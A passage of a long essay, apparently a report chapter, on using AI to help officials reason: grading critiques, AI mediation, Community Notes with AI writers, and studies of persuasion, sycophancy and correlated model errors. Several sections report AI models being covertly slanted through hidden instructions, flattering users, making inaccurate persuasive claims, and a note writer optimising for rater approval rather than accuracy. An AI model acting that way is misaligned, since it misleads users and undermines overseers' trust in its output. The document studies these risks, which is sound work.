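Gabriel Recchia's entry recommended building datasets that train and test skills such as spotting errors and misleading statements. Cooper and colleagues have done something similar for philosophy, grading objections because they could not grade conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. If Alice has already limited her claim to finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, and people who disagree about utilitarianism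 can still agree on that.

The dataset, dated September 2025, contains 951 critiques of short texts. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was to the text, how well the attack succeeded and whether its claims were correct. The team had AI models rate the same critiques and measured each model's error by how often it put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to bigger mistakes. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, against 0.173 for random ratings. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess is that developers train models to reason mostly on mathematics and coding, and that this training does not carry over to judging critiques, which supports Dai's worry.

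One of the mistakes involved an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think impossible:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, with a fluent explanation that a hurried analyst might well accept. The "ought" is implicit in the second premise, since all her beliefs can be true only if she is right about what people ought to do.

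The test has weaknesses. A single researcher rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The AI-written critiques were also disproportionately weak, so a model could score well partly by recognising their style.

A second test, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, June 2026), is more favourable to AI. It uses MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover. Leading models' answers had earned only about 60 to 75 per cent of the marks. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists themselves, three leading models' lists captured 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers' lists contained. Zhu and Lazar also had AI models reword the 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria that seemed too specific, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

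The result for the lists is useful, but the rise in scores is less convincing. More general criteria are easier to meet, and the model that proposed the new wording was among those whose scores rose. After the change, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0 and beat the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4, so the reworded test is weak evidence of which models reason well.

The models and the philosophers also left out different things. Across 100 cases, the models raised 829 points about uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective that the philosophers missed, and the philosophers raised 285 that the models missed. The philosophers more often raised effects on careers and institutions. The office can therefore use AI to extend its analysts' lists but should not use it to replace them.

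Neither test covers the leading models of late 2026, which are probably better. Bentham's Bulldog places current models below PhD students in philosophy and above most undergraduates, but that is one writer's impression.

### Working through one argument

Suppose the developer writes: "The government permits road traffic, which kills 2,000 people a year. Our model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills ten million. That is 1,000 deaths a year on average, so the government should permit our model too." The analysts can work through this argument in five steps.

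1. *Map the premises.* An analyst writes the argument as numbered claims, and then asks AI what is missing:
   - (a) The government permits roads, which kill 2,000 people a year.
   - (b) The model would kill 1,000 a year on average.
   - (c) The government should permit anything that kills fewer people on average than something it already permits.
   - (d) The model's benefits are at least as large as those of roads. The AI adds this one, which the developer had left out.

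   Claim (b) is factual and fragile. If the yearly chance of disaster is more than one in 5,000, the model kills more people on average than roads do, and no forecaster has a record that could distinguish one in 5,000 from one in 10,000.
2. *Search for counterexamples.* The analyst asks for cases that satisfy claim (c) but seem clearly wrong. A company that deliberately poisons one customer a year kills far fewer people than roads do, and no government would permit it. The analysts therefore limit claim (c) to accidents.
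3. *Have AI argue both sides.* One model attacks the repaired argument and another, from a different company, defends it. Each has to name the claim it is discussing. The attacker says that a government can lower speed limits when road deaths rise, but gets no second chance after ten million deaths. The defender replies that the same objection would rule out dams. The analysts rate each point for centrality and strength, as Cooper and colleagues did, and then have the models swap sides.
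4. *Test for consistency.* The attacker's point suggests a second principle, that the country must also be able to recover from the worst case. The analysts apply both principles to other risks:

| Case | Average deaths a year | Permitted if below road deaths? | Permitted if the country must also be able to recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 50,000 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
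| Virus laboratory with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing ten million | 100 | Yes | No |
| The developer's model | 1,000 | Yes | No |

The second principle answers the defender's point about dams. But if the government already funds such a laboratory, analysts who adopt the principle must either oppose the laboratory or find a relevant difference. They might say that its research prevents pandemics, but then benefits matter more than the principle allows. Philosophers use the term *reflective equilibrium* for the point where, after such adjustments, principles and judgements about cases fit together.
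5. *Record what changed each analyst's mind.* After every step, each analyst writes down how likely it is that the conclusion is right. One might go from 70 per cent to 45 after seeing how fragile claim (b) is, stay at 45 after the poisoning case, and drop to 30 after the comparison with the laboratory.

The fourth step needs one more precaution if AI also gives verdicts on the cases. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent. The analysts can add a sad but irrelevant story to each case and ignore any AI verdict that changes.

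AI can also check whether philosophers have already answered an objection. Richard Yetter Chappell's competition entry proposed a map of the whole philosophical literature that would show which objections remain unanswered. Maximilian Noichl's entry included a pilot map of work on the philosophy of AI.

The exercise gives the minister good reason to reject the comparison with roads, but it does not show that the minister should refuse the release, because the developer may have a better argument.

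### Whose view it is

The analysts could follow all five steps and still present the model's opinion as their own, because the AI suggested and worded both the missing premise and the counterexamples. (A later section covers the evidence that models shift users' opinions.) Carlsmith describes an extreme case in which an AI system can predict how a person's answer will change with the wording of the question, so it has no obviously neutral way to ask.

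One reply is that people can check the steps of an argument even when they cannot check its conclusion. Any analyst can confirm that the poisoning case satisfies claim (c), or that a one in 5,000 chance of ten million deaths comes to 2,000 expected deaths. Cooper and colleagues also note that both sides of a philosophical debate often recognise the same arguments as important, although few such debates have been settled. In one of their examples, four people each gave a critique of a voting system an overall rating between 0.27 and 0.35.

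This reply is good for short arguments but weaker for long ones. If an argument has 20 steps and each has a 98 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all 20 are sound is only about 67 per cent. An AI system could also write an argument so tangled that nobody finds the flaw, a problem researchers call *obfuscated arguments*. The office should ask for short arguments and set aside any it cannot break into steps.

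Checking the steps of an AI's argument does not reveal objections the AI never raised. Analysts should therefore write down their own objections before they see the AI's, and an analyst who dislikes the provisional conclusion should choose some of the questions. Analysts should also give the AI's account of its own interests no more weight than its account of its own safety.

People's own checks can also be biased. Forethought's podcast discussed the danger that people will reject moral conclusions because they seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. An analyst who rejects a conclusion should therefore have to name the step in the argument that fails. Cooper, the main rater of the dataset, checked the cases where she disagreed most with the best AI raters. That can catch slips, but it can also pull human standards towards the model's. The team kept every original rating, and the office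 should likewise never overwrite its log. If most changes of mind in the log followed points that only one model raised, the analysts should go through the argument again with a different model before they advise the minister.

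## Helping groups reason and settle disputes

Analysts at the hypothetical office may still disagree after working through the developer's argument. Suppose six would accept the release with conditions and four would refuse it. The health ministry wants the model in hospitals this year, the security ministry wants a delay, and the developer disputes one of the office's findings. A long meeting might not settle these disputes, and the most confident speakers would probably do most of the talking. AI tools can now do part of a mediator's work, including for groups too large to meet.

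### How an AI mediator drafts a statement

The best-tested of these tools is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure for a group of about five people:

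1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predictions to hold a simulated election. Its voting rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
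4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves.
5. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too.
6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In the office, the first winning statement might be "We would accept the release if an independent laboratory tests the monitor first." The four who would refuse might object that no test helps once the public has downloaded the model. A revised draft could add that the developer must keep the model on its own servers, which some of the four might accept.

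Each question takes about 15 minutes. The members never speak to one another, so nobody can dominate, but they also lose the chance to build relationships, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the trials found

In one trial, 75 groups compared the Machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a trained participant who could earn a bonus for each winning statement. The groups preferred the Machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The Machine's statements were longer, which helped, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The Machine produced its statements in seconds, compared with several minutes for the mediators. Tessler and colleagues see speed and scale, more than superior skill, as the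 main practical advantage.

The criticism step seems to help. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so the researchers had other groups rank revised statements from two versions of the system, only one of which was given the criticisms. The groups preferred the statements from the version that had them.

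Groups were also less divided afterwards. The gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change equals about one such move in every five discussions. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge, but when a human mediator's statement won, the group converged about as much as with the Machine. The procedure may therefore matter more than the AI, and an office without the software could have a colleague follow the same steps.

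Most of these participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, representative of the UK population, discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly left out the expert testimony usual at such events, so the participants may have converged without learning anything new about prisons or asylum.

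These are still the main results in the field. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay, notes that there has been much speculation about AI in deliberation but relatively little empirical work.

### Maps of disagreement and public consultations

The Habermas Machine aims to produce a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts it with Polis, an online tool that shows the structure of a group's disagreements. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike into clusters. It then highlights the statements that have support in every cluster. In the office, Polis might show that all ten analysts want an independent test and disagree only about how much a delay would harm patients, so they would not need to argue about the test again.

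Governments also use AI to summarise public consultations. The UK's Consult tool, which sorted responses to a consultation on the water industry, identifies the themes people raised but does not look for agreement among them. Its results reflect the views of people who chose to respond, which may differ from the public's.

*Habermolt* points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them, which would let more people take part. But someone too busy to join a discussion may also be too busy to check what their representative said, and any agreement would then be among AI systems rather than the people they represent.

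### How Community Notes selects a correction

Some disputes are about whether a claim is misleading. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can propose a short note that adds context to a post, and other volunteers rate it. This system, called Community Notes, uses more than a simple vote count to decide which notes appear, and Meta has since adopted a similar rule for its own platforms. Under Meta's *Community Notes*, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful.

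Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, explain how the software does this. It treats each rating as 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful, and fits this formula to all of them:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers people's viewpoints from who has rated the same notes alike, without using labels for left or right. The inferred viewpoints closely match political leanings. The last term accounts for the support a note gets from people who share its slant, and the note's score is the support that remains. In 2022 a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear.

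Suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. Nobody is unusually lenient, and the baseline is 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90% | 70% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 10% | 70% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 74% | 70% |
| Midpoint between the two sides | 0.5 | 0.7 |
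| Score (midpoint minus baseline) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Appears on X? | No | Yes |

Note A wins a simple vote because there are more left-leaning raters, but the software attributes much of its support to the note's viewpoint, which it puts at −0.4. The formula then gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for left-leaning raters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for right-leaning raters, which matches the ratings. Note B has no slant that could account for its support, so it gets the higher score. The real software also pulls every score towards zero, especially for notes with few ratings.

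In a randomised test on Twitter, people who could see the notes on a post were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet it. In a survey, notes made people about 26 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But Fortune (2025) reported that more than 90 per cent of proposed notes were never published, and some published notes appear after most people have seen the post.

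### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers' AI systems propose Community Notes, to get more notes out sooner. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested this arrangement, in which both people and AI write notes but only people rate them.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for AI writers. A new AI writer must first submit 50 test notes, of which at least 95 per cent must have working links and at least 98 per cent must pass a filter for abuse. The number of notes it may then publish depends on its *hit rate*, the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. Human writers score about 1.4 per cent on roughly the same measure,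 because raters find almost as many of their notes unhelpful as helpful.

Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and run the largest AI writer. It drafts several notes for a post, discards those that other models predict will fail, and deletes a published note if its first ratings are bad, sometimes after only three. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that raters approved, while taking up only 22 per cent of the raters' work. Among posts with an approved note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI writers and 30 per cent only from people, so the two seem to cover largely different posts. Approved notes per day have risen by 86 per cent since AI writers started, although other changes at X may account for some of this.

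An independent field test gives a better idea of quality. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the lead was smallest on the right. Yet only 13 per cent of the AI notes appeared on X, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this gap to timing. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so the human note usually came first and collected more ratings. When they counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18). The delay mattered less by June 2026, when SpaceXAI's writer was first on 60 per cent of the posts where both it and someone else proposed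 a note.

Other assessments disagree about how good the AI writers are. R Street Institute's *New R Street Study* reported that they outperformed people in an analysis of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Columbia Journalism Review found that AI notes were not obviously better or worse than human ones, with large differences between developers. Both findings can be right, because a few strong AI writers with large quotas can raise the overall figures while many others remain mediocre.

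That concentration is a problem in itself. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts, which it described as anonymous, wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If those accounts share a blind spot, some kinds of false post may go uncorrected. SpaceXAI has since published its writer's code and a list of the accounts it uses, so outsiders can at least look for gaps.

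The office can't run the Community Notes software on ten people, because a note needs about ten ratings to appear. The office can still copy the principle by requiring one analyst who favours the release and one who opposes it to approve every correction to the briefing.

### Judging sources

Correcting claims one at a time does not show which sources deserve trust. Forethought's *Design sketches* includes three tools meant to do so. The tools are still designs, so the evidence for them is much weaker than for Community Notes.

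*Rhetoric highlighting* flags sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. For example, a developer might write, "Independent tests confirm that our monitor catches sabotage," and cite a laboratory's test of an older version on 50 short tasks. A tool could compare the sentence with the cited passage, then flag the word "confirm" and the failure to mention the monitor's version and the size of the test. Sentences that cite nothing would be harder to judge, because people on opposite sides of a dispute often disagree about which wording is misleading.

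*Reliability tracking* shows how accurate a person's or organisation's past statements on a topic have been, and warns readers about those with a bad record. An overall record can mislead because accuracy may vary by topic. If an AI developer has made 40 statements that can now be checked and 36 were true, its record looks good. But 30 of the 40 may have been about prices and release dates, all of them true, while the other ten were about safety and only six of those were true. Ten statements is also a small sample, so the developer's long-run accuracy on safety could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. A company that knew about the tool could also improve its record by publishing obviously true statements and keeping its doubtful claims too vague to check.

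*Provenance tracing* lets a reader click on a claim and see where it came from and how well supported it is. Suppose five reports in the office's file say that monitors catch 95 per cent of forbidden actions. Tracing might show that the figure in all five came from one blog post about 20 attempts, so the office has one weak source instead of five. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes a version that scores every link in the chain. A reader would have to combine those scores with care, since five links that are each 90 per cent reliable give a chain that is about 59 per cent reliable.

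Tracing is much easier if authors record a document's origin when they create it. Ben Goldhaber argues in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* that AI has made this more practical, because software no longer needs the information in one exact format. For a government, the easiest first step is probably to ask developers to attach the source of every figure in a safety case.

### The 2025 fellowship

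The Future of Life Foundation tried to get tools like these built through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. The fellowship offered researchers and developers $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, on pilot projects that would help people make sense of complex situations and coordinate. The foundation hoped some of the projects would grow into new organisations.

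*World's First AI Community Note*, by Nathan Young, gives the clearest account of a project the foundation funded. Young's team built one of the first AI note writers on X, and it wrote the first AI note that raters approved. One model searched the web and another drafted a note. The software then opened the linked page to check that it supported the note, and further filters removed notes on jokes and trivial errors. People saw its notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. Young still called the note writer mediocre. It often wrote that something had not happened based on only a few search results, so the team instructed it to state only what was in its source.

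There is little public evidence of which projects people still use. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a reply to a reader said that several 2025 projects were continuing, many with the foundation's support, but did not name them. For scenario planning, the reply recommended a tool called Deep Future. Among AI note writers generally, 19 of the 32 accounts that had qualified and published a note by June 2026 were still active.

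### Choices for whoever convenes the group

If the office runs a Habermas Machine session for the two ministries, the choice of participants may determine the result. The Machine's first statements gave minority opinions weight in exact proportion to their numbers, about 29 per cent on average. If the health ministry sends eight people and the security ministry sends two, the first draft will favour the health ministry even if the software works perfectly. The organiser can test for this by repeating the session with five people from each ministry. If the recommendation changes, the first one depended on who took part. An open consultation can be skewed in the same way, for example when 9,000 of 12,000 responses are near-identical letters. AI can now reword every letter, so counting distinct texts is no longer enough, and the organiser may need to verify that the senders are real people.

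The wording of the question also matters. "Should patients have to wait for a model that could save them?" invites a no that supports the release, while "Should the public bear the risk of a model that nobody fully understands?" invites a no that opposes it. Each ministry could write one version, and the organiser could give each to a random half of the group. Very different results would show that the wording, more than the participants' views, had produced the answers.

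A minority's reasons can disappear from a summary that looks balanced. Tessler and colleagues found that revised statements gave the minority a weight of 0.36, more than its 29 per cent share. But they measured where each statement fell between agreeing and disagreeing, and a statement can be balanced on that scale while omitting the reason that mattered most. For example, a security ministry might warn that thieves could steal an AI model from the developer's servers, and the summary might promise only "strong safeguards". To guard against this, each participant can write down, before the session, one sentence that the summary must not lose. Someone from outside the group then checks for it and attaches it as a dissent if it is missing.

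Finally, someone other than the organiser must be able to audit the model. X publishes the Community Notes code and ratings, which made possible the analysis in a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The analysis showed that notes appeared too slowly, and X announced a trial of a new scoring method that November. With a closed model, participants may never learn why their preferred draft lost. The office should keep all the opinions, drafts and rankings and rerun the session on another company's model. If the new winning statement makes a different recommendation, the choice of model decided the outcome. A developer's model should not mediate a dispute to which the developer is a party.

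### Whether agreement is worth seeking

Some critics object to the goal as well as the methods. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of them. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise and how to combine opinions already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends.

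The most obvious objection is that a group can agree on something false. Suppose the office counts 12 missed attacks in a test log and the developer counts four. A mediator might well get both sides to endorse a statement like "the monitor missed about eight", which neither side's evidence supports. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

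They reply that other democratic processes have the same weakness, and that organisers should add safeguards such as expert testimony and a balanced mix of participants. They also point out that a group statement need not express a single view, since people may endorse one that fairly describes their remaining disagreement. This is a good answer when the question is what to do, because the ministries have to act together even if they never agree on how much risk is acceptable. It does not help with the test log, where one count is closer to the truth.

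Defenders of Community Notes have a stronger case on facts, because notes need sources and must persuade people who usually disagree. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. But those notes had already met the system's standard for being shown. Note A in the example above could be a true correction that stays hidden because one side dislikes it. The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence that a post is accurate, especially on divisive subjects. Fortune reports that researchers expect the system to work best where there is already broad consensus.

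AI writers may make this worse. They earn larger quotas by winning approval, and SpaceXAI trains its writer on what raters have found helpful. Its evaluation measures approval, speed and the use of raters' time, but not accuracy. Someone could test for this by having experts check a random sample of approved AI notes each month. If accuracy fell while approval stayed high, the writers would be learning to please raters with less accurate notes.

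The office and the developer can agree on a definition of a missed attack before anyone recounts the disputed log. Forethought also proposes cheap AI arbitration, in which a neutral system rules quickly on such disputes. Both sides could give it the definition and the raw log, and have a person check a sample of its rulings. The ministries can then use the mediator to work out what the minister should do about the corrected number.

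## Keeping advisory tools from steering or homogenising their users

Six of the office's ten analysts would now accept the release with conditions. Suppose only two of them would have done so in the first week, before the analysts used AI to screen papers, explain results, forecast and argue about ethics. The evidence may have changed the minds of the other four, or the tools may have.

Advisory tools can mislead an office in three ways. A developer, a government or an intruder may have deliberately biased a tool. A tool may also be biased unintentionally, for instance through *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. Several tools may make the same mistakes, so a second tool may seem to confirm the first when both are wrong. The more an office depends on its tools, the less likely it is to notice any of these problems.

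### Deliberate bias

It takes very little effort to slant an AI adviser. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) slanted GPT-3.5 by adding a hidden instruction to every message that users sent. One version answered as a liberal, one as a conservative, and one was neutral. The researchers randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to one of the three, without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, participants played a city mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, first alone and then again after talking to the chatbot.

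Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved about 8 per cent of the budget out of education and welfare and into public safety and veterans' services. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved about 8 per cent the other way. The average conversation had only five exchanges. The office's software adds text to its analysts' questions, and anyone who can edit that text could steer the analysts in the same way. These people might include a contractor or an intruder as well as the developer.

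The bias was hard to spot because it lay in the choice of subject. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the three chatbots' persuasion techniques, but the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. Only 54 per cent of people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who did not. That comparison is weak because the groups were small and noticing the bias was not randomly assigned.

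Warning people about a chatbot's bias can make them less receptive to good advice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment from the winter of 2025–26 that randomly assigned 2,144 Americans to see different messages about a chatbot's political bias, or no message, before it tried to change their minds. The chatbot was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased, even though it was arguing truthfully for the mainstream view among economists. Telling analysts to be suspicious of AI in general could easily have the same effect, so they need to know which tools are biased and in which direction.

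*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

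Most of the persuasive effect came from facts, or what looked like facts. Models that the researchers told to offer facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The more persuasive set-ups were also less accurate, with about 30 per cent of claims inaccurate in the most persuasive ones, against 16 per cent on average. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Models that make many claims quickly seem to get more of them wrong. The team also trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, which was a leading model at the time, so an intruder would not need access to a leading laboratory.

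For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to have come from writing more text, faster. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

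Whether listeners thought a speaker had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the speaker's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is less reassuring for a minister who decides within days of the conversation, or for an analyst who talks to the same tool every morning.

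The people whose opinions moved in these experiments were all members of the public, mostly recruited online. There is much less research on officials. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, a 2026 paper about chatbots as advisers to legislators, compared chatbots' output on Romanian bills with the official explanatory memoranda but did not test whether the chatbots changed any legislator's mind. Knowing more about an issue may protect people a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

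### Flattery

A sycophantic adviser can be both harmful and popular. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again than people who used a less flattering one. The flattering answers mentioned the other person less often. An analyst who complains to a chatbot about a difficult developer might get the same kind of answer.

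It is less clear whether flattery distorts decisions more generally. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected people to move further apart.

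The best explanation for the convergence is that even a flattering adviser mentions things that people have overlooked. On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The convergence was weaker when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, but even then, people's choices were no further apart than without AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared an extra-sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one that already flattered its users, and participants found the extra-sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. The study of personal conflicts used a comparison model that did not flatter users. The two studies seem to disagree about whether people like flattery, but both results make sense if people like some flattery and current models already provide about as much as they want. In that case, developers have little commercial reason to add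 more flattery or to remove what is there.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants thought AI advisers more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than human ones, but neither kind of adviser changed how much they gave to charity, compared with no advice. In the debating team's last experiment, however, an AI instructed to raise money for Save the Children had more than three times the effect of professional fundraisers. The most likely reason for the difference is that the fundraising AI had a goal and a strategy for reaching it. The office should probably worry more about an adviser with an aim of its own than about one that is too agreeable.

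Conlon and Schwardmann's result also has a downside for the office. If ten analysts consult the same chatbot before they compare notes, they may agree more because it gave them all the same answers. The minister would mistake this for ten people independently reaching the same conclusion.

### Several advisers, one mistake

Asking more than one adviser is the obvious remedy, but it helps only if the advisers don't share all their errors. Suppose three AI advisers answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. A majority vote is then right 89.6 per cent of the time, and all three are wrong only 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of the time. If they share every error, a majority vote is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single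 adviser, and all three are wrong the other 20 per cent.

Real advisers are somewhere between fully independent and always giving the same answer. Suppose three advisers give one common answer on 40 per cent of questions, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and answer the rest independently, each with the same 80 per cent accuracy. The majority is then right 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.896 = 85.8 per cent of the time.

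| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 85.8% | 80% |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 8.5% | 20% |
| Answer is right when all three agree | 98.5% | 88.1% | 80% |

Partial sharing lowers the majority vote's accuracy by less than four points, but makes unanimous errors ten times as common. This would harm the office most if it treated agreement among its tools as near proof and checked only the questions they disagreed on.

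The middle column, where the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.4, is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies when they judged other models' answers, and 0.40 between Google's models. So switching companies added almost no independence.

Statisticians can convert such a correlation, *r*, into the number of independent votes that *N* advisers are worth:

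*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous they were right 91 per cent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But models' errors are also correlated on questions with definite answers.

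*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. Voting or choosing among their answers could not have solved those problems. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the single best model.

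Forecasting has the same problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Those models are now old. Combining AI forecasters still helped in the Metaculus tournaments, perhaps because their builders gave them different information and methods, but similar forecasters do not provide independent opinions.

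Spiro also tested whether experienced human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, their forecasts moved in the direction the models would have predicted, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so the result is inconclusive. Human errors before ChatGPT already resembled the models' errors across five subject areas. Five areas is a small sample, but the resemblance suggests that the models learned some of their mistakes from people, in which case human reviewers would share some of them.

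### Narrower writing, ideas and research

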